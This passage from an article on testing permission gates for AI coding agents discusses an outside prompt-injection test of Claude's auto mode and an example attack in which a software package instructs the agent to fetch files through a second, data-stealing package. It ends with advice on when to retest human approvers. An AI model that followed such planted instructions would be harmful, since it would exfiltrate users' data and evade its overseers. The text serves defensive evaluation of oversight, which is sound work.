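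Measuring what a gate adds requires attacks that often succeed without it. A second outside test, by Trajectory Labs, didn't meet this requirement. It tried 72 attacks that hid instructions in what the agent read, running each one ten times, and none succeeded against recent Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode or any permission prompts, so auto mode had almost nothing left to prevent. The test is strong evidence that the models resist these attacks on their own, but it provides very little evidence about the gate.

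Simon Willison, who wanted independent confirmation of the results on hidden instructions, gave an example of an attack that might get through. A software package could include instructions for the agent to download some model files before running its tests, using a second package that secretly steals data. Willison doubted that any version of auto mode could stop this, and preferred to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. That precaution reduces the harm when a person or an automated check misses an attack, however often either one does.

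Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This may be sensible, since such changes are rare enough to examine properly and the reviewer may know things the software doesn't. But Anthropic's experiment didn't test developers reviewing occasional changes to their own live systems. An organisation that follows the advice should run that test, and should keep the automatic check during human review unless the results show that reviewers do better without it.

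### When to test again

A test result describes one combination of people, software and work. In an interview with Michigan Law, Price argues for monitoring how well the human and the AI perform together over time. Some changes call for a new test straight away:

- *A new model.* The agent may make different mistakes or describe its requests more persuasively. An update to an automatic reviewer counts too. Anthropic's comparison with OpenAI's Codex was already in doubt when it appeared, because OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer the week before.
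- *A new interface.* Even a small change can hide the deciding fact or move the "approve" button. Changes to other notifications can matter as well, since people who get used to one kind of box may pay less attention to others that look like it.
- *A different workload.* This includes more requests per person, longer sessions, tighter deadlines and a change in how common dangerous requests are. A new filter changes the workload even if nobody touches the prompt, because it changes which requests reach the approver.
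- *Different staff.* New approvers may not know which files matter. Experienced ones may lose skills they no longer practise, so a team with no turnover also needs testing from time to time.
- *An incident.* If a real dangerous request gets through, testers should add harmless variations of it to the seeded cases and check whether approvers catch them.

Each retest should include some cases that are about as difficult as the earlier ones, so that the results are comparable, and some that reflect the change. Detecting a drop in the catch rate from 75% to 60% takes about 150 independent cases before the change and 150 after it. An organisation that can introduce the change to a random half of its approvers first can compare the two halves directly and return to the old version if the new one does worse.
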